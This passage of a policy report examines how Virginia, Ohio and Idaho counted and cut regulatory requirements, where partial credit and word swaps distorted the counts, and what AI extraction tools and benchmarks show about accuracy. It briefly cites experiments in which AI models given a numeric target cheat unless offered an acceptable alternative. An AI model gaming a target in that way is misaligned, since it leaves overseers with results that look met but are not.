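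Extracting duties by meaning has also become cheap. *DOCKET* (2026), a benchmark on public comments about proposed rules, used GPT-5-mini, a small 2025 model, to list the obligations, permissions and prohibitions in about 40,000 federal rule documents for $67.60. The prompt covered requirements phrased without a word like "must", so "Enter the total production of clean coal" should count. The low price doesn't show that the lists are accurate, but it weakens the argument that any method better than counting words would cost too much to run on a whole code.

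Models are less reliable at extracting the details of a duty. *RegExtract* (2026) tested models on 46 regulations about PFAS, a group of long-lasting industrial chemicals. Performance varied with the model, the prompt and the type of information, and the researchers saw substantial room for improvement. Their strict scoring sometimes marked correct answers wrong because the wording differed from the answer key, so the scores may understate how useful the models were.

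### Applying a rule to a case

To judge whether a rule is still needed, a reviewer has to work out whom it affects and what its exceptions do. *DeonticBench* (Dou, Brena and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of reasoning on tax, immigration and housing law and on airline baggage policies. The best score on the hardest tax calculations was 44.4 percent, from OpenAI's o3, a 2025 model. The researchers picked those 35 cases for their difficulty, and newer models have since replaced all the leading ones they tested, so the score doesn't show how often today's tools make errors.

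A more lasting result is that accuracy depended heavily on the setup. When o3 wrote programs to calculate answers to hard baggage-fee questions, it was right 18.5 percent of the time without worked examples in the prompt and 90.8 percent with them. An agency therefore can't learn much about how accurate its own tool is just from knowing which model it uses.

A tool's accuracy can change even if nobody at the agency touches it. *Confidently Wrong* (Simpson, Kozak and Doake, 2026) tested rules with nested exceptions, such as "A is required unless B applies, unless C overrides B". In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 got 7 of 68 scenarios wrong under an invented law on certifying spacecraft. Ten more attempts at each of the seven produced no correct answers, so asking again would not have exposed the mistakes. By April, the error rate had fallen from about 10 percent to 1.5 percent, with no change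 in the model's name or version number. Simpson and colleagues sell a competing rule engine, so they have an interest in stressing this instability. Still, an agency that tested its tool in March would have had an outdated result a month later, and the next unannounced change could make the tool less accurate.

Virgolin, Haszprunar and Regenold (2026), in *Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?*, put 110 questions about the EU's AI Act to five purpose-built assistants and three off-the-shelf ones, and found that specialist development alone did not guarantee better answers. STARA's large lead over general research tools in early 2025 shows that good design could improve results at that time, but other vendors' tools need to be tested separately.

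### Why a wrong deletion costs more than a miss

A single accuracy figure gives the same weight to overlooking an obsolete rule and marking a needed rule for deletion. An overlooked rule stays in force, and the next review may catch it. If a needed rule is deleted because nobody notices the mistake, people lose its benefits, and the agency has to go through a full rulemaking to restore it.

It also hides the effect of how rare obsolete rules are. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a code has 10,000 sections and 10 percent are obsolete. A tool flags 90 percent of the obsolete sections (its sensitivity) and leaves alone 90 percent of the needed ones (its specificity).

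| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obsolete | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Needed | 900 | 8,100 | 9,000 |
| Total | 1,800 | 8,200 | 10,000 |

The tool classifies 90 percent of the code's sections correctly, yet half of the sections it flags as obsolete are needed. Raising its sensitivity to 99 percent would barely help, because it would flag 990 obsolete sections and the same 900 needed ones. Raising its specificity to 99 percent would cut the number of needed sections on the list from 900 to 90.

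Suppose that losing a needed section does ten times as much harm as removing an obsolete one does good. Deleting all 1,800 sections unread would then do ten times as much harm as good. Even if the tool had 99 percent specificity, deleting every flagged section unread would only break even. The agency would also break even with the original tool if reviewers read the whole list, approved deleting every obsolete section and caught nine in ten of the wrong flags. So the agency needs careful reviewers even with a tool that most people would call accurate. Wrong flags occur in practice. Housing department staff reported errors in the federal tool's output, and missing citations caused false positives in Virginia.

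The tool is still useful because reviewers have to read 1,800 sections instead of 10,000. But as the agency removes obsolete sections, a larger share of the flags will be wrong. Suppose the agency removes the 900 obsolete sections the tool found, keeps the needed ones, and runs a second tool that has the same error rates but makes different mistakes. Only 100 obsolete sections remain. The second tool would flag 90 of them along with 900 needed ones, so about ten in every eleven flags would be wrong. If the agency still has a target to meet at that point, its reviewers will be under the most pressure to approve deletions when the flags are least reliable.

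## Virginia's records: how a 35 percent reduction was reached

Virginia published the final results of its regulatory count in January 2026, the day before Governor Glenn Youngkin left office. According to the Virginia Office of Regulatory Management's *End of Administration Report* (2026), state agencies had cut their requirements from 335,511 to 215,727, a reduction of 35.7 percent and well beyond the 25 percent Youngkin had ordered in 2022. The office listed figures for all 66 agencies, and two departments accounted for most of the reduction. One had mainly moved duties from the code into individual permits, and the other had earned credit for making houses cheaper to build.

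### What counted as a cut

Virginia had tried this before, in 2018, when the legislature told two agencies to cut their requirements by 25 percent and the rest to count theirs. *The Virginia Model* (Bull and McLaughlin, 2026) reports that each agency seems to have counted in its own way, which made the agencies hard to compare. Bull's 2023 *Regulatory Reduction Guide*, a 16-page set of counting rules, was meant to fix this. Bull ran the program, so Bull and McLaughlin's account is supportive, but they concede a good deal.

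The guide avoided several weaknesses of a word search. Agencies counted a requirement whenever the text legally required or forbade something, even if it used a softer word such as "should". A sentence requiring applicants to pass an exam, pay a fee and supply references counted as three requirements, while a choice between an exam and five years' practice counted as one. Agencies earned credit only for easing duties on outsiders, which answers one of Short's objections. They also had to count requirements in incorporated documents and guidance, so they couldn't lower their total by moving a rule from the code into a manual.

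Duties required by statute were exempt unless the statute left the agency any choice about the details. The baseline of 335,511 therefore covers only discretionary duties on outsiders, so the office's claim to have streamlined 35 percent of the regulations in the state's code is too broad.

The guide's most unusual feature was partial credit, which let an agency that eased a requirement count a fraction of it as removed. When the Board for Barbers and Cosmetology cut the training for cosmetologists from 1,500 hours to 1,000, the requirement stayed in the code but became a third shorter. The office multiplied the number of requirements involved by 0.33 and credited the board with the result. Such fractions presumably explain how the Department of Health Professions finished with 7,083.17 requirements. The Heritage Foundation's *Virginia's Regulatory Reforms Are Role Model for Other States*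 defends the practice, arguing that a target for the number of regulations would let agencies game the system and leave the heaviest burdens in place.

Guidance had its own target, a 25 percent cut in total words.

### Safeguards and warnings

The guide told agencies not to eliminate requirements critical to public health, safety and welfare. Youngkin's 2022 order also required a cost-benefit analysis of every change to a regulation or guidance document. Together, these rules resemble the protection that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell recommend for whatever a score omits.

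Agencies wrote more than a thousand of these analyses, most of them under ten pages. They had to compare at least three options, including leaving the rule alone, but did not have to choose the one with the largest net benefit. The agency seeking credit for a cut also wrote the analysis of it. Even so, Virginia asked for far more evidence than a count. By comparison, only about 2 percent of federal rules get a full analysis.

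Bull's guide also warned about edits that improve the figures without helping anyone. If an agency replaces a 30-day deadline with "timely", the rule looks more relaxed, but litigants may argue about what "timely" means. Cutting the examples from a guidance document makes it shorter and less useful. The people who ran the program therefore foresaw the kind of damage that deleting the last sentence of the coal-production instructions would do.

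Some sensible changes had odd effects on the count. The Department of Wildlife Resources removed dozens of requirements by merging similar hunting rules for bear, deer, elk and turkey. Hunters had less to read, but their duties stayed much the same. The Board of Nursing gave midwives another way to practice by creating a less demanding license, but this added requirements to the code. The four people in Bull's office worked through such cases with the agencies.

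### Where the reduction came from

| | Baseline | January 2026 | Reduction | Share of total drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Housing | 161,262 | 113,025 | 29.9% | 40% |
| Transportation | 73,618 | 29,845 | 59.5% | 37% |
| All other agencies | 100,631 | 72,857 | 27.6% | 23% |
| Total | 335,511 | 215,727 | 35.7% | 100% |

Even without housing and transportation, the agencies together would have met the 25 percent target, but their results varied widely. The office reports that 46 of the 66 agencies, or 70 percent, reached the target. That figure includes 20 agencies that had no requirements to cut or too few to take part. Excluding those 20 from the total leaves 46 agencies with a count, of which 26, or 57 percent, reached the target.

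Five agencies finished with cuts of between 25 and 26 percent, and none finished between 23.3 and 25 percent. The number of agencies is small, but this is the pattern one would expect if some agencies stopped cutting once they reached the 25 percent target. The Department of Health cut only 0.8 percent of its 14,475 requirements, so the target evidently didn't force every agency to cut a quarter of its requirements. Bull and McLaughlin attribute most of the shortfalls to pruning that those agencies had already done before 2022.

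Agencies removed more than 57,000 requirements by dropping incorporated documents, and almost all of the housing department's reduction of 48,237 came from partial credit. If those two groups don't overlap, all other repeals and simplifications in the state add up to at most about 14,500 requirements, or 12 percent of the total reduction. That is also about 12 percent of the requirements outside the housing code and the dropped documents, so ordinary line-by-line reform achieved roughly half the target rate.

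### Documents that left the code

The Department of Transportation had made permit holders comply with thousands of pages of outside documents. In June 2024, Bull announced in the office's newsletter, *ORM Regulatory Modernization Highlights* (2024), that the department would drop several documents on highway entrances, which contained over 10,000 requirements. In the May 2025 issue, Bull reported that the department had also dropped documents on roadside vegetation, which contained 9,353. The September issue announced the removal of over 12,000 more from the rules on land use permits. According to the November issue, dropping a single document on transferring subdivision streets to the state removed 13.5 percent of the department's baseline, or about 9,900 requirements. These four steps account for at least 94 percent of the department's reduction.

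In the first three cases, the department said it would instead write the relevant duties into each permit. Bull and McLaughlin acknowledge that permit holders will "still be expected to comply with most of the same requirements". The count fell by tens of thousands while most of the duties stayed in place, which is a fairly clear case of divergence in a real program.

People did gain something. Bull notes that the vast majority of requirements in these documents would not have applied to any one permit holder. Suppose a document contains 9,000 requirements and a contractor needs to follow 40. Writing those 40 into the permit lowers the count by 9,000 and leaves the contractor's duties unchanged, but it could save a day of reading. That saving also reduces burden and probably matters most to small companies, but it is much smaller than the count implies.

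The change may also have a drawback. Anyone can read a regulation and comment before an agency changes it, but when officials set terms permit by permit, a company can't easily tell whether a competitor got an easier deal. Coglianese and colleagues' warning about agencies with too much freedom to grant exemptions seems to apply here. The guide denied agencies credit for moving duties into guidance, but duties that the department moved into permits were no longer counted in the total.

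The Department of Energy made its largest cut more simply, by no longer requiring people to follow one edition of the National Electrical Code, which was nearly 20 years old and contained 6,675 requirements. In his June 2025 issue, Bull explained that other, equally valid standards existed. People could now choose among them, although any standard they chose would have its own requirements. The deletion equaled 2 percent of the state's baseline and put Virginia past its 25 percent target.

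Many of the dropped documents were not working as binding rules. The office found that agencies no longer enforced some, had never meant people to follow every provision in others, and had incorporated some guidance by mistake. Removing such documents tidies the code and makes the law easier to find. Of the 476 incorporated documents in Virginia's code, 42 percent had no link, and copyright kept some out of public view.

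Virginia kept the unenforced documents in its baseline and counted their removal as a cut, whereas British Columbia lowered its baseline and claimed no reduction when its reviewers found double counting. The cases differ because Virginia's documents were legally binding on paper. But if Virginia had subtracted all 57,000 requirements from its baseline, as British Columbia did with its errors, its reduction would have been about 22.5 percent instead of 35.7 percent.

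In the November newsletter, Bull also praised the Department of Professional and Occupational Regulation for reading its rules word by word. The department had streamlined over 200 requirements across three professions by cutting training hours, simplifying paperwork and allowing electronic filing. The document on subdivision streets, which the transportation department had judged out of date, counted for nearly fifty times as many. An agency that cared only about its score would have looked for old documents instead of cutting training hours.

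### The building code

The housing department's target was harder to meet because the department had judged 98.5 percent of its 161,262 requirements critical to health, safety or welfare in its September 2024 report, which the office reprinted. It could freely remove the other 2,477, but a 25 percent cut meant removing about 40,300. To reach the target by deletion alone, it would have had to remove nearly 38,000 requirements it considered critical.

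The department turned to partial credit instead. It compared the cost of building a typical new house under Virginia's code with the cost under the International Residential Code, the national model that Virginia adopts with amendments. The amendments made the house $24,102 cheaper to build. The department divided this by $93,870, a home builders' association estimate of what regulation adds to the price of a new home, and got 25.7 percent.

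| Virginia's amendment | Saving per house |
|---|---|
| Fire sprinklers not required | $9,387 |
| Steeper stairs allowed | $6,000 |
| Fire-resistant material under floors not required | $4,044 |
| Less wall insulation allowed | $3,528 |
| Other changes, net | $1,143 |

Bull and McLaughlin explain that the office calculated the credits by multiplying the department's number of requirements by its percentage reduction in costs. They give that reduction as 29.9 percent but don't say how it relates to the 25.7 percent figure. The difference amounts to about 6,800 credits. Even if the department had also deleted every requirement it considered non-critical, those deletions would account for only about a third of the gap.

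The 25.7 percent figure compares Virginia's code with a national model, although a reader would expect a comparison with Virginia's previous code. If the state had already waived an item in an earlier edition, waiving it again saved builders nothing new. The department also counted requirements in the model codes as Virginia had amended them, so the 161,262 presumably never included the waived items.

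The denominator, $93,870, doesn't match the numerator either. It covers all regulation, including zoning and workplace safety, and the housing department doesn't control most of it. A figure for building codes alone would have been smaller and given a larger percentage, so this probably worked against the department. But the office then applied the 29.9 percent to everything the department regulates, including 8,658 requirements for amusement rides. Those requirements yielded about 2,600 credits, although the percentage came from a calculation about the cost of a house.

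The department priced every amendment that raised costs but only the larger ones that lowered them, so it may have underestimated the savings in construction. It also left out later costs. For example, it counted the savings from installing thinner insulation but not the higher heating bills. Its table also puts no value on the fires or falls that the stricter rules might prevent, although sprinklers, stairs and floors make up 81 percent of the savings.

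Some of these changes may well be worth it. Bull and McLaughlin argue that a buyer of a modest townhouse could reasonably decide that sprinklers aren't worth roughly $10,000, and that the state should leave the choice to buyers. But fire can spread between townhouses, which puts neighbors at risk too, so the savings alone can't settle whether the change was good.

### Does partial credit fix the proxy?

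In the cosmetology case, partial credit did correct a flaw in the count. A plain count would have treated 1,000 hours of training the same as 1,500, whereas partial credit counted the board's change as a one-third reduction. Both figures were in hours and concerned the same requirement.

The housing credit also did some good, because it took away the department's reason to delete critical protections. The experiments on AI models suggest that people or systems given a target behave better when they have an acceptable alternative to cheating, and partial credit gave the department one.

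But the calculation converted a percentage of dollars into a number of requirements, so the result depends on how many requirements the agency already had. An agency with 1,000 requirements that achieved the same 25.7 percent saving, or $24,102 per house, would have earned 257 credits, while the housing department earned 48,237. The state's total of 119,784 adds these credits to requirements that other agencies actually removed. Readers can't tell from the 35.7 percent figure that two-fifths of it rests on an estimate of house prices.

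Virginia could have left the housing department out of the count and reported its savings separately in dollars. The remaining agencies cut their requirements by 41 percent, so the reported reduction would have been higher than 35 percent. If the department had stayed in the baseline without any credit, the statewide reduction would have been 21 percent, short of the original target. The result could therefore differ by as much as 20 percentage points depending on how one department's code was counted.

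### The $1.4 billion in savings

The office estimates that all these changes save Virginians over $1.4 billion a year, or $420 per household. Bull and McLaughlin list the main items from when the total stood at $1.2 billion:

| Change | Estimated yearly savings |
|---|---|
| Building code | $723 million |
| Faster professional licensing | nearly $180 million |
| Shorter stormwater handbook and faster permits | $123 million |
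| Simpler permit for construction on underwater land | $47 million |

These four items come to about $1.07 billion, or 89 percent of the total at the time. The building code alone still makes up about half of the later $1.4 billion. The building code estimate is the $24,102 per house multiplied by 30,000 new houses a year, so it has the same weaknesses as the credit. Any savings would also go mainly to builders and buyers of new homes, although the office describes the $420 as money in every household's bank account.

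The licensing figure reflects a drop in average processing time from 33 days to 5. Starting work a month earlier is worth a lot to a plumber or electrician. But an office can process applications faster without removing any requirements, so the figure is weak evidence on whether cutting the number of requirements saves money.

The estimated savings from the stormwater handbook changed considerably. Bull put them at $234 million a year in the July 2024 issue of his newsletter, while *Regulatory Reduction*, the Virginia Office of Regulatory Management's one-page summary of the program, gives $124.2 million. Bull and McLaughlin's figure is close to the lower estimate. The handbook revision itself looks like a real improvement, because the Department of Environmental Quality cut the handbook from over 11,000 pages to about 2,250 and increased the number of ways to comply from 54 to 77.

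Bull and McLaughlin write that, in many cases, the actions that streamlined the most requirements also saved the most money. Their example, the building code, is circular because the office calculated the department's credits from its savings. The transportation department is a better test because it removed actual text, and they cite it as an example of large reductions that did not necessarily save much. The underwater construction permit replaced case-by-case permits with a general one, a kind of change that they say can add requirements while reducing burden. In these cases at least, the count of requirements was a poor guide to where the savings were.

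They also argue that the estimates are conservative because they omit the investment and innovation that lighter regulation might encourage. That could be true, but the agencies produced the estimates themselves, and the office presents the $1.4 billion as savings without subtracting any benefits that people lost.

### Half the words in guidance

Agencies cut their guidance from 24.2 million words to 12.2 million, a reduction of 49.7 percent. According to the Virginia Office of Regulatory Management's December 2025 *ORM Regulatory Modernization Highlights*, this came almost exclusively from removing whole documents. Eleven agencies removed everything they had on the state's regulatory website, a total of 2.7 million words, or 23 percent of the cut. The office says they usually did so because the material didn't meet the legal definition of guidance, but people may still need to read material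 that has been reclassified.

Other reductions involved actual editing. The Department of Social Services combined five versions of its child and family services manual into one and cut 556,935 words, according to Bull's January 2025 issue. Caseworkers are probably better off with one manual than with five, provided the new one kept the instructions that mattered.

The baseline looks rough. For 19 agencies, which had about half of all the guidance, the starting figure is an exact multiple of 250, most likely because staff counted pages and assumed 250 words on each. The Department of Labor and Industry, for example, went from 1,939,000 words, which is a multiple of 250, to 137,783, which is not. If agencies estimated the first figure and counted the second, part of the change may come from switching methods. The office labels the lengths approximate in its table, so the two decimal places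 in its reported reduction of 49.69 percent are misleading.

### What the AI pilot added

Youngkin launched the AI pilot on July 11, 2025. By then, agencies had cut 26.8 percent of requirements and 47.9 percent of guidance words, according to the Office of the Governor of Virginia's *Governor Glenn Youngkin Issues Executive Order 51* (2025). A spokesman said AI had played no part in reaching the first 25 percent, the Royal Examiner reports.

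Bull explained in Route Fifty's *Virginia looks to AI to 'supercharge' streamlining regulatory requirements* (2025) that the tool looked for discrepancies between each regulation and the statute that authorized it. It was also meant to compare Virginia's rules with those of other states. In Bull and McLaughlin's cosmetology example, if the least restrictive state requires 800 hours of training and nothing suggests that its cosmetologists are worse, Virginia should consider whether its own requirement is too high. The comparison raises useful questions, but a lack of evidence may only mean that nobody has studied the matter.

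Officials were under some pressure when they received the tool's suggestions. Youngkin raised the goal for cutting requirements from 25 to 35 percent that same month. Agencies had four weeks to report their planned changes, according to the Washington Examiner's *Virginia expands use of AI to cut red tape under Youngkin order*. Government Technology reports that, from 2026, agencies were also to use AI, with people still involved, in the reviews that state law requires every four years. These accounts describe a target for officials but don't mention any number that the AI system was told to reach, so the pilot is not an example of a model optimizing a count.

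The tool scanned every guidance document on the state's website and usually suggested shortening it by 10 to 50 percent. Agencies began acting on the suggestions, but many said they had too little time. The office thought agencies could eventually cut another 20 percent of the remaining words. This would have been riskier than most of the earlier cuts to guidance, because agencies would have had to decide which examples and exceptions to keep in documents that people still used.

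Comparing regulations with statutes was difficult because the regulations' citations are often incomplete. Each section of Virginia's code cites at least one authorizing statute, but it may omit relevant parts of the state budget and almost never mentions federal law. Without a complete citation, the tool had to search all of Virginia and federal law, which the office found very slow and prone to false positives. A requirement from an uncited federal rule could easily be mistaken for the agency's own choice. The office recommended that agencies complete their citations, which would also help human reviewers.

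The published figures put a rough limit on how much of the reduction AI can explain. After the launch, the count fell by another 8.9 percentage points, or about 29,900 requirements. Transportation's cuts rose by 22,800, from 20,973 in late June to 43,773 by January. The department had been dropping incorporated documents since 2024, so it probably didn't need AI to come up with the idea. The office had a tool for scanning such documents, but it arrived too late to process them all. The remaining cuts after the launch come to about 7,000 requirements, or 6 percent of the four-year reduction, and agencies would probably have made some of them anyway. For guidance documents, the limit is about 430,000 of the 12 million words.

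Virginia's record is therefore mostly evidence about how officials respond to a target. It can't show whether AI makes gaming worse, because officials had done most of the work before they started using AI.

### The program's end

Youngkin's successor, Abigail Spanberger, ended the program on June 30, 2026. *Executive Order 17* (Office of the Governor of Virginia, 2026) rescinded the orders behind the reduction target and the AI pilot, along with the *Regulatory Reduction Guide* and all guidance on the pilot. The order refers to the "former" Office of Regulatory Management.

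The order gives no reason for any of this. Spanberger's first order as governor, in January, had asked agencies for budget, regulatory or policy changes that would lower costs for Virginians, according to the Office of the Governor of Virginia (2026). She was evidently still interested in cheaper regulation, but that doesn't explain why she dropped the count or show whether she objected to the use of AI.

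Under the new rules, agencies must still review their regulations every four years. They must consider whether each one is still needed, what complaints the public has made, how complex it is and whether it overlaps with other law. The order sets no numerical target and doesn't require agencies to use AI. It also rescinds the manual agencies used for cost-benefit analysis, which was one of the old program's better safeguards. The state's budget department will still analyze the economic effects of most proposed regulations, but agencies no longer have to analyze every change to guidance.

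The order doesn't reverse the cuts agencies had already completed. If the transportation department wants one of its incorporated documents back in the code, it will have to propose a new regulation.

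## Ohio, Idaho and other states: caps, word totals and AI tools

Under Virginia's guide, agencies were to count duties however they were worded. Ohio's statute lists the words to count, which makes the count easier to check but also easier to lower without removing any duties.

### Ohio's 30 percent target

Section 121.95 of the Ohio Revised Code required agencies to list the restrictions in their rules by the end of 2019. The law describes a restriction as something that requires or prohibits an action, but also says that any rule containing "shall", "must", "require", "shall not", "may not" or "prohibit" has one. These terms are close to RegData's five, and Ohio's Department of Development took the law to mean that every occurrence of them counts as a restriction.

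Senate Bill 9 of 2022 added a target under *Section 121.951* of the Ohio Revised Code, which required each agency to cut its restrictions by 10 percent by June 2023, 20 percent by June 2024 and 30 percent by June 2025. An agency that missed the last deadline has to remove two restrictions for each new one until it reaches 30 percent. The penalty is mild, because every agency had already been under a two-for-one rule since October 2019. An agency that falls short can also ask for a smaller target, according to the copy of the law on FindLaw. The law bans merging two restrictions into one to satisfy the two-for-one rule, but the ban's wording doesn't include the 30 percent target.

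To make the cuts last, the law also bars an agency from adding restrictions that would undo a reduction it has already achieved. Since July 2025, *Section 121.953* of the Ohio Revised Code has also barred agencies from adopting a rule that would push the state's total number of restrictions above a cap set by legislators on the Joint Committee on Agency Rule Review. The cap is roughly 70 percent of the original count, and it applies even to new safety rules, regardless of their benefits.

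Wolpert's *Regulatory Restrictions Inventory Summation Report* (2022) put the starting total at 155,233 restrictions in 27 agencies. The agencies had written 64,305 of these under their general powers and said that state or federal law required most of the others. A 30 percent cut meant removing about 46,600 restrictions, equal to 72 percent of the 64,305 that agencies were clearly free to drop.

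That percentage is rough because agencies classified their restrictions differently. The Department of Medicaid listed none of its 6,260 as required by law, although federal law governs much of its program. The Department of Aging listed all but 16 of its 1,842 as required, then cut its count by 46 percent. Either Aging had overstated how many the law required, or much of the text it cut duplicated duties that still exist elsewhere.

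### What the agencies removed

The Joint Committee on Agency Rule Review's *S.B. 9* (2024) collects 25 reports in which agencies explain their cuts. Some of the cuts clearly helped people. The Department of Mental Health and Addiction Services had required hospitals to register beds with the Department of Health even though it already licensed them itself. It dropped that requirement, so hospitals now report to only one agency.

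The same department reconsidered a proposed ban on "transitional holds", a form of physical restraint, after psychiatric hospitals said staff needed them as a last resort against violence. That decision involved weighing patient safety against staff safety, neither of which is measured by a count of restrictions.

Other agencies removed text that nobody was following. The Department of Veterans Services repealed its rules for a children's home and a Vietnam War bonus program, neither of which had existed for decades. The Department of Development repealed rules for its own defunct programs and said this had "coincidentally" lowered its count. Such repeals make the code easier to search, but they don't save veterans or businesses any work.

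Only the Department of Aging broke down its cuts by reason. Of the 363 restrictions it removed in the year to June 2024, it listed 234 as no longer useful, 101 as duplicates of other rules or laws, and 28 (about 8 percent) as removed to reduce the adverse impact on businesses. Some of the restrictions that were no longer useful may also have taken up people's time, and one small agency can't represent the whole state.

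Ohio's Department of Agriculture had cut only 0.36 percent of its restrictions by June 2023 but reached 31 percent a year later, mainly by replacing its own text with references to federal or national standards. Ohio doesn't count restrictions in documents incorporated this way, whereas Virginia did. A company that already follows a national standard may well prefer a reference to it over a separate Ohio version. But the company still has to comply with the standard, and the lower count doesn't show whether its duties became lighter.

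The Ohio Environmental Protection Agency rewrote some of its rules to match federal ones, which exempted them from the count. This reduced the burden on companies, and possibly the protection for the public, if the Ohio rules had been stricter, but not if they had differed only in wording. In 2024, the legislature also exempted rules that the Department of Insurance needs for national accreditation. The department expected its new inventory to "reflect additional reductions" as a result.

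Some agencies focused on removing or avoiding the listed words. The Department of Higher Education, which had cut its count by 34 percent, said it aimed to avoid them where possible when drafting new rules. The Department of Youth Services reported removing 124 "regulator words" in a year. The law gives agencies criteria for choosing what to cut, such as whether a rule is still useful, and requires each agency to explain how it applied them. Youth Services' full explanation was "For the purpose of reducing regulatory restrictions."

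The Department of Development described the problem most openly. It had cut its count from 992 to 889, or 10 percent, and said it could go further only by deleting provisions vital to its programs or by replacing the listed words with others of similar meaning. It said the second method alone would get it to 30 percent. It added that many of the words it had to count appeared in definitions or in instructions to the department itself, two of the problems Short had identified.

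Development said it would look for a better solution with the committee before swapping any words. A year later, the Ohio House of Representatives' *Agencies Submit Third Year Regulatory Reduction Reports* (2025) listed it among the agencies that had reached 30 percent in 2024. To get there, it would have had to remove another 195 restrictions in the last few months of that year. The announcement doesn't explain how it could have done so, and the list may be wrong.

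These reports are better evidence about regulation than the experiments on AI models, because they come from officials with a real target. They show that at least one agency knew it could meet the target with edits like the one that turned "This must include" into "Include" in the coal-production form, but not how many agencies made such edits.

### Attempts to stop word swaps

The Ohio Senate's 2025 version of the state budget, described in the Ohio Legislative Service Commission's *H.B. 96 As Passed by the Senate*, would have made each agency report how often it had claimed a reduction for replacing a word without removing a duty. It would also have defined a restriction by its effect and let the committee recommend that legislators block rules that only swapped words.

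The Ohio General Assembly's amendment *Reporting on regulatory restriction reductions* proposed deleting the reporting requirement, and the requirement does not appear in the final act. Governor Mike DeWine then vetoed the other changes, according to the Ohio Legislative Service Commission's *H.B. 96 Final Analysis*. The veto also removed a provision that would have let agencies make room for a valuable rule by arguing for an exception to the statewide cap. Ohio was left with a cap based on words and no official estimate of how many cuts only changed wording.

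Senator Andrew Brenner revived part of the plan in the Ohio General Assembly's *S. B. No. 445*. The bill went to a Senate committee in June 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *SB 445* (2026). It again defines a restriction by its effect. But its sentence on word swaps appears in the paragraph about agencies that missed the 30 percent target, and all but two agencies had met that target by then. The bill would also keep the exemption for incorporated documents, so agencies could still use the Department of Agriculture's method.

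### What RegExplorer found

Ohio began using AI on its code in February 2020, before it had a 30 percent target. InnovateOhio, the state's technology office, announced a tool that would compare statutes with regulations and narrow down what staff had to read. The consulting firm Deloitte built the tool, RegExplorer. According to Axios' *Ohio uses AI to eliminate unnecessary words in state administrative code* (2024), staff working for Lieutenant Governor Jon Husted uploaded the regulations and prompted it to identify outdated and duplicate sections. The tool looked for items such as references to telegraphs and cassette tapes, according to the Statehouse News Bureau's *Artificial intelligence axing outdated terms in Ohio regulatory code* (2024).

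Husted's office credited 2.2 million words to this work by the end of 2023, about 13 percent of a code that Husted put at 17.4 million words. Husted told Axios that the job would have been impossible without AI. That is more plausible for spotting where two agencies impose the same duty in different words than for finding "telegraph," which an ordinary text search can do.

Much of the deleted text may have had little effect on anyone. The Ohio Star reports that Husted cited the Lottery Commission, where the state planned to drop 240 rules for games that people could no longer play. Repealing these rules shortens the code without changing what players or shops have to do. It may not help the commission meet its 30 percent target either, since the commission told the committee that it had repealed 158 game rules that were exempt from the restriction count. The same repeal can therefore add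 thousands of words to the official total of words cut without adding to the total of restrictions cut.

None of the 25 agency reports from 2024 mentions RegExplorer or any other use of AI. Many describe staff and lawyers going through rules in the five-year reviews that Ohio law requires. The prompts that Axios describes were for finding outdated and duplicate text and did not include a percentage to cut. Ohio had a numerical target for its officials and an AI tool for finding such text, but the published record doesn't show anyone telling the tool to meet the target.

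### Accountability and low cost

Reformers value the count partly because outsiders can use it to hold agencies to account. The Buckeye Institute, a free-market think tank in Ohio, graded agencies on their progress in *Making the Grade* (2024) and found that two-thirds had met the first deadline. Its *Ohio A Model for Regulatory Reform* (2023) accepts that the state should keep medical equipment sanitary and toxic chemicals out of rivers, but argues that the code goes far beyond this in ways that hurt entrepreneurs and jobs.

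Ohio's records support the claim about accountability. *S.B. 9 Historical Report for Fiscal Year 2023* (Dollenmayer, 2023) describes how the committee asked four lagging agencies to explain at a hearing why they were behind. One of them, the State Racing Commission, had cut 0.19 percent of its restrictions by June 2023 and reported a cut of 45 percent by September 2024. Few agencies would have moved so quickly after a general request to reduce red tape.

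But the commission's only explanation of how it chose its cuts was that it removed restrictions "whenever possible". The committee could see that the commission had removed restrictions, but not whether horse owners and trainers had less to do. Senator Hearcel Craig had raised this problem with an earlier version of the law, objecting in Canary Media's *Ohio Republicans' bill would force state agencies to reduce their rule books* that the word count behind it ignored what rules were for, such as food or building safety.

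The count also took fairly little work to maintain. The committee's staff had a form added to the state's existing filing system so agencies could record each restriction they added or removed. Keeping the baseline consistent was harder. The Department of Developmental Disabilities had 2,828 restrictions in the 2022 inventory but later measured its progress from 3,699. It reported a 59 percent cut, which would have been 46 percent from the original figure. The Public Utilities Commission accounted for typographical errors in its baseline when it reported cutting 3,445 restrictions in one year. An auditor could reconcile these figures, but the headline percentages are less objective than they look.

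By October 2025, 26 of the 28 agencies now covered had reached the 30 percent target. The announcement doesn't name the other two, but its lists omit only the Ohio EPA and Veterans Services. The EPA had the most restrictions, 17 percent of the state's original total, so counting agencies makes the program look more complete than it was. The EPA had told the committee that its rulemakings took an average of 780 days, partly because it consulted the public and the companies affected. The long process slowed its progress toward the target but also gave people time to object to bad cuts.

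People can complain about a particular rule on a website called Cut Red Tape Ohio, and the committee passes each complaint to the agency responsible. Like word counts, complaints are easy to collect, but they are a better guide to burden because each one identifies a rule that bothers someone. They are a weaker guide to benefits, because people seldom write in to praise a rule that has kept them safe.

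### Idaho starts from zero

Ohio asks agencies to find rules to remove, while Idaho asks them to justify the rules they want to keep. Idaho's rules lapse unless the legislature renews them. In 2019 legislators adjourned without doing so, which allowed Governor Brad Little to decide which chapters of rules to bring back. Little's Executive Order 2020-01 then made this approach routine under the name "zero-based regulation". Agencies review their chapters on a five-year schedule, and to renew one they have to start from scratch and consider whether its benefits justify its costs. The state can then report how many words and restrictions have been removed.

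This is a better test than Ohio's target because an agency has to consider what a whole chapter achieves. It is also a good way to remove obsolete rules. Under such a system, Ohio's rules for a closed children's home would probably have expired decades earlier, since nobody would have bothered to renew them.

The difficult cases are rules whose benefits are hard to show. Suppose a rule on dam inspections halves the yearly chance of a failure from 2 percent to 1 percent. Over five years, there is a 95 percent chance of no failure with the rule and a 90 percent chance without it. A clean record is therefore very weak evidence that the rule works, while the dam's owner can show exactly what the inspections cost. If the agency has to prove the benefit from its own five-year record, it will struggle to keep the rule even if a failure would kill hundreds of people. It could make a much stronger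 case with engineering studies and records from other states.

A default in favor of keeping rules has the opposite weakness, because it can leave pointless ones in place. A pointless form that takes each of 50,000 people ten minutes a year wastes more than 8,000 hours annually, but no one person loses enough to campaign against it. Idaho's approach gives the agency a reason to review the form. The standard of proof for keeping a rule should probably depend on what could go wrong without it, so a form would need a stronger justification than a limit on a deadly hazard.

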